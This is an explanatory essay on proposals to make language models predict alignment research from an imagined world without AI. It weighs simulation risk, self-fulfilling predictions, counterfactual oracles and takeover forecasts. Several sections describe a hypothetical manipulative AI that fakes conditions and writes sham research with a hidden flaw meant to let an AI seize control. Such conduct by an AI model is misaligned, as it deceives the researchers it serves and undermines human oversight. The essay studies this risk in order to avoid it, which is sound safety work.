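# Can predictions of human research in a world without AI compete with AI agents?

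## What is being proposed, and what would it have to compete with?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. Researchers in the field worry that AI will become very powerful before anyone knows how to make it safe, and one response is to have AI systems do part of the research. This is circular, because anyone who follows an AI's advice on making AI safe has to trust the AI that gave it.

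In 2022 and 2023, a small group of researchers around Evan Hubinger, who joined the AI company Anthropic during the work, developed a possible solution. They would have a powerful model predict what human researchers would write in a world where nobody had built advanced AI, and then use the predicted research in this one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the approach and describes it as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work out of large language models. But even if it is the safest, people will choose other ways of using AI if those work much better.

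### Predictive models and conditioning

A predictive model estimates which observations are likely given other observations, and pursues no goal beyond that. The closest existing system is a large language model straight after pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a model that predicts what a camera will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that turns events into training data. People write about what happens, some of the writing reaches the internet, and a developer's software collects and filters it. Because what people write depends on what happens around them, a model needs some internal picture of the world to predict their writing well. That real language models work this way is a hypothesis. They might instead be loose collections of heuristics,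 or something worse that only behaves like a predictor during training.

Conditioning means giving the model some observations (the condition), by prompt or by further training, so that it predicts what would follow if they were real. In principle, the model first infers which states of the world would most probably have produced the condition, then predicts what would be observed next. If it is given a record of a researcher starting a project and asked for the record one year later, it has to fill in the year between. The first step depends heavily on the information the model already has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a condition in which Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

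Conditioning therefore selects worlds by how likely they are, rather than searching for the best way to reach a goal. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) gives the example of a request for a lot of paperclips. The model predicts somebody going to a shop and buying a lot of them, whereas a single-minded optimiser might turn everything within reach into paperclips.

The operator can condition the model only on observations, not directly on facts about the world. If a camera watches a diamond in a vault, the operator can condition on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being in the vault, because a thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, if the operator supplies a newspaper report that governments have banned AI research, the model will spread probability over every world in which such a report might appear. The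 ban is hopefully real in most of these worlds, but in others the report is a hoax or a piece of fiction. More documents can make the unwanted explanations less likely but can't rule them out. Extracting what a model has inferred about the vault itself is a separate research problem, called "eliciting latent knowledge", and Hubinger and colleagues designed their proposal for the case in which nobody has solved it.

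### A textbook from the year 4000

*Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) gives the most vivid version of the idea, in a prompt called "Patient Research". In the prompt, humanity agrees in the year 2000 to ban research into machine learning capabilities and to spend 2% of GDP on the alignment problem. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, and software that performs optimisation is overseen as strictly as aircraft software. These arrangements last for 2,000 years. Some people break the ban, but none of them builds a system with human-level abilities in any domain on a specified benchmark. In the year 4000, researchers announce that they have solved alignment and produce a textbook with proofs that its methods work. Over the next century, other people build proof-checking machines under strict supervision and verify the proofs, while researchers who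 had no part in writing the book read it and find no errors. The prompt ends where the textbook's contents should begin, and the model continues from there.

In the story, the ban keeps AI from writing the textbook. The money and the 2,000 years give human researchers a fair chance of finishing it, and the century of checking makes a confident but mistaken textbook less likely. Jermyn would also sample several textbooks from slightly different histories, compare them, and run their proofs through checkers built in the real world.

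A summary like this would probably not work as a prompt. Treutlein (2022) points out in *Training Goals for Large Language Models* that if a prompt gives the date 2030 only in its text, the model cannot distinguish a document written in 2030 from one whose author is pretending to live then. The prompt therefore has to provide evidence for the condition, not just state it. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger (2022) suggest creating documents that the internet of the desired world would contain, such as press statements, news articles and research papers, and ending with the title of the paper one wants to read. They also note that this method can return only text. If the imagined world succeeds because of a political victory, or because its researchers have developed a good feel for the subject, the text will pass on little of that advantage.

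Patient Research is close to a thought experiment, because Jermyn assumed a perfect model that stays accurate under any condition. He acknowledged that the proposal relied heavily on this assumption, and weakened it in a follow-up. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (July 2022) assumes a model that can handle unusual futures but not altered pasts, so every condition has to concern events after the training data ends. This rules out a ban in 2000, because everything the model has read about the years since contradicts it, but allows a ban that starts next year. The restriction matters for competitiveness because a ban that starts next year begins in a world that already has a good deal of AI.

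### Why the imagined world has to be free of AI

Predicting a text means predicting its author, and the better the text, the more likely that author is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game had to come from a machine. Similarly, conditioning on a complete solution to alignment appearing next year makes an AI author more likely, because people rarely solve such problems in a year. The researchers saw a small sign of this in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Asked to continue an essay on the future of AI, it ended by attributing the essay to "an AI writer", though they acknowledge that the model's later training may have contributed.

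The danger is a manipulative AI, meaning a misaligned AI inside the predicted world that shapes the predicted text to influence its readers. Lucassen and Hubinger give a reason such an AI would care about readers in another world, far-fetched as that sounds. An AI that has taken over its own world might reason that people elsewhere will simulate worlds like its own and copy the research they find. It could then spread its influence with little effort by producing a thousand years of sham alignment research, which would need only a subtle flaw that lets an AI take control once somebody builds on it.

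Simulation risk is the chance that a prediction reports what a manipulative AI would write instead of what people would write. This can happen even if the predictive model is neither malicious nor especially clever. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. It would be foolish to take his advice, even though he is only human. The risk grows as the condition given to the model becomes less probable and as the prediction reaches further into a future where somebody might build such an AI.

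This risk also explains why asking a model for future research without adding a condition achieves little. If misaligned AI is unlikely to arise in the real future, predicting that future is fairly safe, but the world was going to be fairly safe anyway. If misaligned AI is likely to arise, the prediction will probably contain it. The method lowers the overall danger only if the condition makes the model predict a better world than the one people are heading for, as the ban does in Patient Research.

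A second reason for excluding AI is that predictions can change what they predict. Suppose traders rely on a model's forecast of a share price. If the model forecasts a fall, they sell and the price falls. If it had forecast a rise, that might have come true too. Hudson and colleagues (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, argue that judging such a system on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable, which may not make the world better. Hubinger and colleagues observe, for example, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Researchers are still working on the problem. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that the danger lies in choosing among several forecasts that would each come true once announced, because any rule for choosing can become a way of steering events.

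If the imagined world contains predictive models, the same problem arises inside the prediction. Its researchers would consult those models, which would also be predicting a world that contains predictive models, and so on.

### From counterfactual oracles to conditioned language models

A remedy for self-fulfilling answers existed before anyone applied it to language models. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" that answers as if nobody will ever read the answer. With some small probability, a device hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time people do read the answer, and the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

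R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and I equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F; minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is one example. Since reward comes only after an erasure, the best answer is E(F | erasure), the expected value of F in a world where nobody saw the answer. Manipulating the readers earns nothing.

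Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the outcome. For example, a company that would have earned 6 with no forecast earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast but stayed above zero when people did. So its forecasts were correct for a slightly different world, in which nobody read them. This is a nuisance when forecasting a share price, but it may not matter for a proof or a design, because a good argument holds in both worlds.

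In 2019 Armstrong offered prizes for the best questions to put to an oracle. He reported in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) that the strongest entries for the counterfactual kind had the oracle describe what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult piece of work themselves. These entries already contained most of the later proposal. In practice, though, somebody would still have to do the work after each erasure so that the system could score the answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, described a version in which erasures happen only inside the world model that the AI plans with.

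The 2022 posts applied the idea to language models. Jose credits the strategy to a writer known as Janus. Treutlein linked it to oracles by arguing that a language model trained only on text people have already written never gets feedback on the effects of its own predictions, so its training is at least compatible with reasoning like a counterfactual oracle. This doesn't guarantee that the model will reason that way, because the training data neither rewards it for taking its influence into account nor penalises it for doing so in new situations.

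Hubinger and colleagues then tightened the requirement, concluding that the condition probably has to remove all powerful AI from the predicted world. An erasure keeps readers from seeing one model's answer, but other predictors in that world might still forecast what the model would have said, and people might act on those forecasts. To address the worry about manipulation, it would be enough for all the AIs in that world to be reliably aligned. Avoiding self-fulfilling predictions requires an imagined past, present or future with no advanced AI, in which people do the research. Much of the proposal's disadvantage comes from this requirement, since it removes the help of good AI along with the threat from bad AI.

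### What it would have to beat

The alignment tax is the extra expense or lost capability that comes with choosing the safer way to build or use AI. Hubinger and colleagues split the question of whether this tax is bearable into two parts.

Implementation competitiveness is whether the desired kind of model is about as easy to build as the alternatives. Their case for it rested on how developers built language models in 2023. Most of the computing power went into pre-training, which already produces something like a predictive model. If later training only selects a condition, such as having the model predict a helpful assistant, then asking it to predict a human researcher is a variation on normal practice. But if later training turns the model into something other than a predictor, developers would have to drop that training or change it substantially, making the desired model harder to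 build.

Performance competitiveness is whether the model, once built and used as intended, can do what rival systems can. A developer might get a predictive model as a by-product of ordinary training, at almost no extra cost, and still find that conditioning it carefully gets far less out of it than other methods would.

One rival is human research without the model's help. Jermyn's follow-up modestly suggests asking the model to predict what the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post such work, will contain in five years. The gain can be measured by how much time the answer saves real researchers. A good prediction would put them five years ahead, but if the safe conditions only yield what they would have written by next spring, they gain almost nothing and have still taken on simulation risk.

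The other rival is the agent, an AI system trained to pursue tasks by planning, acting, using tools and reacting to results. An agent can run a real experiment and look at the outcome, so it doesn't need an imagined world. In 2022 Jose expected that laboratories might reach very powerful AI through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, or by building language models into agents. He thought it unlikely that language models would get so far ahead that these competitors stopped mattering. Treutlein left competitiveness out of his analysis. Agents now carry out research tasks inside the companies that build them, so the comparison is no longer hypothetical. It is also somewhat lopsided, because the reason for predicting people was to avoid having to trust an AI's own research, and comparing output alone doesn't measure that benefit.

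The proposal could fail to compete in three ways. First, safe conditions might yield too little research. This is most likely if alignment needs serial research, where each step depends on the one before and extra workers cannot replace extra time. Second, the research might be good but arrive later, cost more, or be worse than an agent's. Third, developers might decline to use the method even if it works well enough. Jose raised the possibility that reinforcement learning on a sufficiently powerful language model would turn it directly into an optimiser. If so, any developer able to run Patient Research would also have most of what it needs to build the agent.

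## How much research can be requested before the predicted world becomes implausible?

To gain much from a predictive model, the operator has to ask for something unlikely, such as a lasting ban on AI research or a proof that appears decades early. Simulation risk grows as the request becomes less likely. Lucassen and Hubinger quantify this trade-off in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*.

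### The price of an unlikely condition

Let n be the model's prior probability that the predicted world has no manipulative AI, and let c be the probability that the condition arises in a world without one. For the remaining worlds, Lucassen and Hubinger assume the worst case, in which the AI knows what operators will ask for and can always make it appear, so the condition arises with probability 1.

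Take n = 0.99 and c = 0.01, and picture 10,000 worlds drawn from the model's prior. In 9,900 of them there is no manipulative AI, and the condition comes about in 99. In the other 100, the AI fakes it every time. That leaves 199 worlds that fit the condition, and people wrote the output in 99 of them, or just under half. In general:

P(people wrote it) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

| Chance of the condition without a manipulative AI (c) | n = 0.9 | n = 0.99 | n = 0.999 |
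|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The odds that people wrote the output are c × n/(1 − n), so a condition that is ten times less likely makes those odds ten times lower. The odds are even when c is about equal to the chance of a manipulative AI. Hubinger and colleagues call this point a floor. If an operator conditions on something less likely than a malign superintelligence already existing, they should expect the output to be what that superintelligence would write. Conditions about the future can't lower the floor, because an AI that already exists could fake those too.

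Both n and c are the model's probabilities, which may differ from the operator's. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that has worked out enough about international politics to consider a major nuclear war extremely unlikely. An operator who thinks such a war fairly plausible might condition on it because it would set back AI research, and get a manipulative AI's output instead. For future events, the operator may be able to check for such a disagreement by asking the model for its probabilities beforehand. This check is much harder for an altered present. The model might also give a fairly low n because it is uncertain what other AI laboratories are doing.

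Each detail added to the story of a ban makes the story less likely to be true. If it contains five independent details, each with an even chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 32. At n = 0.99, the probability that people wrote the output is 98% with one detail and 76% with all five. So Lucassen and Hubinger advise thinking in specifics when estimating whether a plan would work, but then conditioning on the broadest statement that would be enough. This conflicts with the need to give the model evidence for the condition, although no document is evidence against an AI that could fake all of them. Documents that would almost certainly exist if the ban were real hardly lower c, but surprising details do.

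The conditions that reduce plausibility least may be those that change an outcome that depended on chance. Lucassen and Hubinger imagine researchers who can see in hindsight that their agenda failed, that a rival agenda would have succeeded, and that they chose between the two more or less at random. They could then take a model trained on data from before the choice and have it predict the world where they chose differently. If the choice was close to a coin toss, this condition reduces the predicted world's probability by only about a factor of two.

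### When predicting beats acting

People could try a plan in the real world instead of predicting a world where it worked. Suppose the plan has a 10% chance of success. At n = 0.99, predicting a world where it succeeded yields human work 91% of the time. The prediction does much better because conditioning on success selects the one world in ten where the plan worked, but it also selects every world where an AI faked the success.

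Predicting beats acting whenever nc/(nc + 1 − n) is greater than c, which simplifies to:

c < 2 − 1/n

At n = 0.99, predicting wins for any plan with less than a 99% chance of success. The threshold falls to 67% at n = 0.75 and 33% at n = 0.6, and predicting never wins at n = 0.5 or below. In 2022, Lucassen and Hubinger guessed that predicting was better, except when the plan was really good or the model's training data was recent enough to push n below 0.5.

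Prediction has another advantage that the formula leaves out, which is that the imagined researchers only have to write the solution down. A plan that solves the problem on paper but destroys any chance of using the answer would be excellent to condition the prediction on, even though it would be terrible in reality.

The comparison also makes predicting look better than it is, for two reasons. First, it assumes that a prediction of honest human work always succeeds, meaning that the work is correct, real researchers understand it, and developers apply it in time. If this happens only with probability q, the chance of success is q times the figures above. Second, it compares predicting a long shot with attempting the same long shot, when it should compare predicting with the best other strategy available, which may be to carry on with ordinary research.

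If that alternative succeeds with chance s, predicting is better only when the odds that people wrote the output exceed the odds of s. This gives a lower limit on c:

c > (1 − n)/n × s/(1 − s)

The first factor is the odds of a manipulative AI and the second is the odds that the alternative succeeds.

| Chance that the best alternative succeeds (s) | Least likely condition worth using at n = 0.99 |
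|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.001, or 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | about 0.01, or 1 in 100 |
| 0.9 | about 0.09, or 1 in 11 |

Better alternatives therefore reduce how much research is worth requesting. If honest human work succeeds only 80% of the time, the limit at s = 0.5 rises from 0.010 to 0.017, and no condition is worth using once the alternative's chance of success reaches 80%. Lucassen and Hubinger do not recommend going near the limit. Near the limit, the operator accepts a huge chance of undetected disaster in exchange for better results in the remaining cases, and would need extraordinary confidence in the estimates of n and c. Stopping is also an alternative, and they expect it to become the better choice eventually.

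Time pressure has a similar effect. In a toy example from *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, alignment research needs 35 years on average and advanced AI arrives after 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two times are independent, the research finishes first about 8% of the time. Predictions that save five years would raise this to 24%, so they are worth using unless the simulation risk is above two thirds. If the averages are swapped, so that the research needs 25 years and the AI arrives after 35, the research already finishes first 92% of the time. Saving five years then raises this only to 98%, so any simulation risk above about 6% outweighs the gain. People can therefore reasonably request much stranger worlds if they are probably going to fail than if they are on schedule.

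### The hazard of long horizons

Even if no manipulative AI exists at the start, somebody in the predicted world might build one during the years the model is predicting. Lucassen and Hubinger note that a very weak condition followed by a thousand years of history would probably end with a misaligned AI writing the output, whereas ten years might be fine.

The simplest way to include this is a constant yearly chance h that such an AI appears. The chance of getting through t years without one is (1 − h)^t. If the condition concerns only the beginning of the period, as a ban does, the two hazards multiply:

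P(people wrote it) = nc / (nc + 1 − n) × (1 − h)^t

Suppose that n is 0.99, h is 10% a year, and a ban that would cut h to 1% a year has a 5% chance of happening. An operator could ask for future research with no condition, or could first condition on the ban.

| Years predicted | No condition | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 82% |
| 2 | 80% | 82% |
| 5 | 58% | 79% |
| 10 | 35% | 75% |
| 20 | 12% | 68% |

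For a one-year request, the harm from the ban's improbability outweighs the danger the ban removes. The two balance at a little under two years, and by ten years the ban is far better than no ban. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them, because any condition that suppresses AI does a fixed amount of harm at the start and has a benefit that grows with the length of the request. Very long requests need a very strong ban, though. For a 2,000-year request like Patient Research to have a 90% chance of avoiding a manipulative AI, the yearly chance of one appearing has to stay below about 1 in 19,000.

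Conditions on the end of the period are much more dangerous, since an AI built halfway through can fake them too. With n still at 0.99 and h at 10%, we could ask for a complete solution to alignment in five years' time. If people have a 10% chance of solving alignment unaided, the probability that they wrote the answer is only 12%. Asking for the solution within one year leaves less time for an AI to appear, but it also makes human success less likely. If people's chance of success falls to 1%, the probability that they wrote the answer drops to 8%.

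A language model also may not predict the future at all, since it has never seen any text from the future. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even when nothing in them pointed to a particular year. But its answers were inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. If so, a request for research from five years ahead would return present-day ideas with a later date.

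As remedies, they suggest that developers either train on text in chronological order, so that the model always practises predicting what comes next in time, or label every training document with its date and web address. An operator who has to settle for predictions of an altered present avoids the years in which somebody might build an AI, but can request only research that people could plausibly have written by now.

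### Five years of research, in 2022 and in 2026

In July 2022, Jermyn described a modest request for the Alignment Forum as it would look in five years. This request needs no unlikely condition. Almost all of its risk comes from the five-year horizon, so the risk depends on when people expect powerful AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected it unusually early, had a median date of 2029 at the start of 2022, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. That median fell about two years after the end of Jermyn's five years. By December 2022 his median had moved to 2027, so the request looked more dangerous to him than it had a few months earlier.

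Forecast timelines are now much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post Kokotajlo co-wrote, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

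Ege Erdil expects slower progress. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

To compare these forecasts, assume that each implies a constant chance per year, and carry it forward for five years.

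| Forecast | Implied chance of such AI within five years |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2022: even odds by 2029 | about 39% |
| Erdil, November 2026: 20% before 2029 | about 41% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: 35–65% before 2028 | about 85–99% |

This is crude, because the forecasts concern slightly different events and the yearly chance probably isn't constant. Erdil's late median for full automation suggests that a constant rate overstates his expectations for later years. Still, the more sceptical side of the 2026 debate is about where an unusually bullish forecaster was in 2022. A request with the same 39% chance would reach only about six to sixteen months ahead under Lifland and colleagues' estimates.

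These percentages overstate simulation risk because powerful AI is not necessarily manipulative. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a closer measure in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of AI taking over in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. The ban example above also used a yearly chance of 10%, which leaves a 59% chance of no takeover after five years. Takeover risk is still an imperfect measure, because an AI that took over might not care about readers elsewhere, and AI could shape what people write without a takeover.

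The forecasts may also make a slowdown a more plausible condition. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks a pause is reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, though he admits that this view is not widely held. Because prominent people are already arguing for a pause, news of one would need less explanation than in 2022. But the pause would have to be long, since six or twelve months for companies to fix their security would add little to a five-year horizon.

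An operator would be unwise to rely on precise values here. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all underestimated it. Anyone who had used those forecasts to choose a safe horizon would have requested too many years of research.

### Does the manipulative AI always succeed?

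The limit rests on the assumption that a manipulative AI can fake any condition. It has to prepare the right observations before an operator in another world asks for them, and it might guess wrong. If it guesses correctly with probability p, the formula becomes:

P(people wrote it) = nc / (nc + (1 − n)p)

With n = 0.99, c = 0.01 and p = 0.1, the result is 91% instead of 50%. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the floor falls in proportion.

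A commenter on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* proposed exploiting this by choosing conditions at random. If ten strategies would work equally well and the operator picks one at random, the AI can do no better than guess which one to prepare for, so p is at most 0.1. There might even be a thousand weather patterns that would each nudge politics in a useful direction.

The reply was that the gain is probably an illusion. For example, there might be four helpful events, each with a one in four chance of happening. If the operator conditions on a particular event and the AI knows which, the odds shift fourfold towards manipulation. If the operator picks at random, the AI guesses correctly a quarter of the time, which is how often the event happens anyway, so the odds don't shift. But the four events have to be mutually exclusive, because otherwise the AI could arrange several at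 once. Four exclusive events with a one in four chance each cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened anyway, and the operator would have got the same help with no condition.

If each event instead has a one in eight chance, the AI still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so the odds shift twofold. Conditioning on "one of these four events happens", which has a 50% chance, also shifts them twofold. In this example, then, drawing lots is just a roundabout way of using a weaker condition. The commenter accepted the point and restated it as a rule to use the least specific condition that works. The person replying wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning the idea, since drawing lots might still have an advantage in more complicated cases.

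The argument seems right, but it only covers uncertainty that the operator creates by drawing lots. A manipulative AI might fail for other reasons, such as misjudging what people in a world without it would want to know. Nobody has a good estimate of how often that would happen.

### Would the model suspect manipulation?

The model's prior probability of a manipulative AI matters as much as the AI's skill. If that prior is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, a condition with a 1 in 1,000 chance still gives a 91% probability that people wrote the output.

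Commenters on *Conditioning Generative Models* disagreed about which worlds a model's prior would favor. One worried about conditioning on a world where nobody runs simulations. The commenter thought such a world was more likely to result from a deceptive AI takeover than from the obvious human explanation, a powerful religion that distrusts computers. The AI would be putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that people elsewhere would simulate it. The general argument was that when a future is very unlikely given the present as people know it, more of its probability comes from pasts that differ from the real one, and that many of those pasts are dangerous.

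This commenter drew on a theoretical argument about idealised predictors that favour whatever has the shortest description. Another participant replied that a language model gets its prior from an enormous amount of text, and saw no reason for it to prefer short descriptions over things that are likely in the world the text describes. They then asked why the dancing AI should be more probable than people doing something odd. Nobody in the exchange really answered this. People have started many strange movements without an AI's help, which favours the second participant. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model can assign some probability to a malign superintelligence without having observed one, and the training data of a model trained in 2026 will include a great deal of text about them.

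Developers could try to raise n by removing text that makes a manipulative AI seem likely. Lucassen and Hubinger list this strategy but warn that it makes the model less capable, so the research it predicts might not be good enough to help.

A model may also find a less dramatic explanation for a surprising condition. Given extremely good alignment research dated today, it might infer that the field started earlier or attracted more people. Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that this would limit how improbable the scenario becomes, and so how strange the predictions get. In the formula, c covers every way people might have produced the observations, including ways the operator never thought of. An operator who pictures only one route, such as a solution found from scratch in twelve months, will underestimate c.

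The same flexibility allows explanations that are harmless but useless. Hubinger and colleagues observe that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious prompt. Given a sufficiently unlikely set of documents, the model might also infer that the text is a prompt and predict how somebody would continue writing it. Such failures reduce the amount of real research an operator gets from strange conditions. The researchers expect developers to solve many of them anyway, because mistaking requests for fiction makes a model a poor product.

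These objections make the limit less exact but don't remove it. If the manipulator is clumsy, the prior probability of manipulation is low, or the explanation is mild, an operator could use conditions ten or a hundred times less likely than the simple formula allows. But the operator would need to know that one of these holds for the particular model and condition, and an operator who was wrong would be reading the output of a manipulative AI.

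### Asking for no more than the model can do

An operator can at least avoid improbable requests that bring no benefit. A condition can only draw out abilities that the model already has. If the model cannot predict a correct solution to alignment, requesting one makes an AI author more likely and returns nothing better than a more modest request would.

Two prompts that Hubinger and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5 show how a grander request can change the claims in a text without improving its substance. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution existed and listed some general steps. When the researchers added "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is Christiano's research organisation) to the start of the title, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and described what it would cover. The text did not contain a solution, and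 the researchers could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

They call the boundary between asking for too little and asking for too much the capability elicitation frontier. The aim is to stay on it by requesting work at the highest level the model can produce and no higher. They suggest listing conditions from most to least likely, measuring how the output improves down the list, and stopping when it no longer does. Specifying that the author is a competent researcher might improve the work, and specifying that the author leads the field might improve it again. If adding that the author has solved the whole problem makes no further difference, the operator should leave it out.

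The method requires measuring the quality of research, which is easier for mathematics with checkable proofs than for arguments about how future AI systems will behave. It also requires several runs, each with some simulation risk, so it makes sense to start with the most ordinary condition and gradually request more research until reaching the frontier.

As models improve, the most advanced research they can do moves closer to what conditioning cannot safely provide. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditions can extend the safe range from what a typical person could do to what the most capable conceivable group of people could do. Beyond that, c is effectively zero, so a model that predicts the work is predicting the output of an AI.

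## Can parallel or repeated predictions get around the limit?

If one prediction can safely cover only a few years of research, an operator could make many of them. The model might predict the same five years a hundred times, with researchers working on different questions each time. Or it might predict five years, then use the results as the starting point for the next five. Parallel predictions help with some kinds of research, although the risk adds up, while chaining predictions mostly fails.

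### Three short requests

Jermyn's follow-up post describes three requests that need little or no conditioning. The first, "Generate", is the request for the Alignment Forum five years from now, or sooner if the operator thinks five years is too dangerous. The second, "Direct", adds the condition that researchers spend more of their time on the questions the operator considers most important. Fields often change their priorities, so this should add little simulation risk. The third, "Ask", is a request for a post that the predicted researchers write after five years of work, about what they wish they had done instead. Real researchers might disagree with the post, but they would learn about the pitfalls of an agenda without spending years on it.

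The requests work best together. An operator can sample many futures of the field, direct them towards different topics, and use the regrets from one batch to choose topics for the next. Jermyn sees no problem with this last step, because real people read an answer and think of a better question. He worries instead about a model predicting people who consult the same model.

The better question carries some information from the old answer, and the formula for a single run shows how much this raises the risk that a manipulative AI wrote the output. Suppose the regrets show that one agenda out of eight was the right one, and that researchers would have picked it an eighth of the time anyway. If the prior probability of a world without a manipulative AI is 99%, the probability that people wrote the output is still 93% after the operator conditions on that choice. Conditioning on the researchers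 already having a theorem that should have taken them years to find would lower that probability far more. So an operator can pass on a research direction with little added risk, but not the results themselves.

### How much of alignment can people do in parallel?

*A note about differential technological development* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Different people can work on 900 of those years at the same time, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four 25-year pieces, and adding people doesn't speed up any of them.

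Five-year predictions could in principle produce all 900 of the divisible person-years of work. For each of the long pieces, they could produce the first five years of work, with 20 years still to do. A thousand more predictions might improve the work from those first five years, but wouldn't do any of the remaining 20.

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is a large group of people studying the first artificial mind, using good tools to see inside it. His example of serial work is developing the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation. That may have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-finished framework and are young enough to replace it. He thinks alignment plausibly needs a lot of serial work.

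Commenters on his post disagreed about how much. One objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering can speed up enormously in wartime. The reply was that alignment had not yet become an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to solve it even in principle. Another commenter thought that a rough "craft" of alignment might be good enough for AI at around human level, which could then help to align its successors. If so, the long theoretical work could be done later. Hubinger and colleagues similarly hope to use predictive models to align the next set of models, rather than to solve the problem for good.

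Computer science gives some support to the idea that extra workers can't always make up for a lack of time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses complexity theory to describe problems whose steps depend on one another and can't be efficiently done at once. It doesn't show how much of alignment research is like this. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) applies the same idea to research by AI. Training runs contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. The need to do some steps in order therefore slows agents too, though faster chips and better tools can speed up those steps.

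Some alignment work can be divided up and done in parallel. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, agents looked for ways to train a stronger model with a weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% after five more days and a combined 800 hours of research. But the agents had a score that showed whether an idea had worked, and Soares's examples of serial work have no such score.

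### Why one run cannot build on another

An operator could try to get a 25-year piece of research by chaining five predictions. The operator would predict the first five years of work, condition on that work existing today, predict the next five years, and so on.

The second condition is a problem because it describes five years of research appearing overnight. Hubinger and colleagues note that even one year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. A large group could have worked in secret and published everything at once. If we generously give this a 1 in 1,000 chance and keep the same 99% prior as before, people wrote the next output only 9% of the time. If the following batch is just as surprising, the chance of the whole condition falls to one in a million, and people wrote the output about 1 time in 10,000.

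This compounding eventually stops, because the model will correctly infer that a predictive model like itself produced the research. Hubinger and colleagues still consider that inference dangerous, since the model may not treat the most likely such predictor as aligned. The inference also means that the predicted world contains a powerful AI, when it was supposed to have none.

The operator could instead date the first batch honestly, five years from now, and ask for the five years after that. Nothing then appears overnight, but the result is a ten-year prediction, and somebody might build a manipulative AI during those ten years. The chain therefore has either an improbable start or a long horizon. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* leaves open how to string runs together safely.

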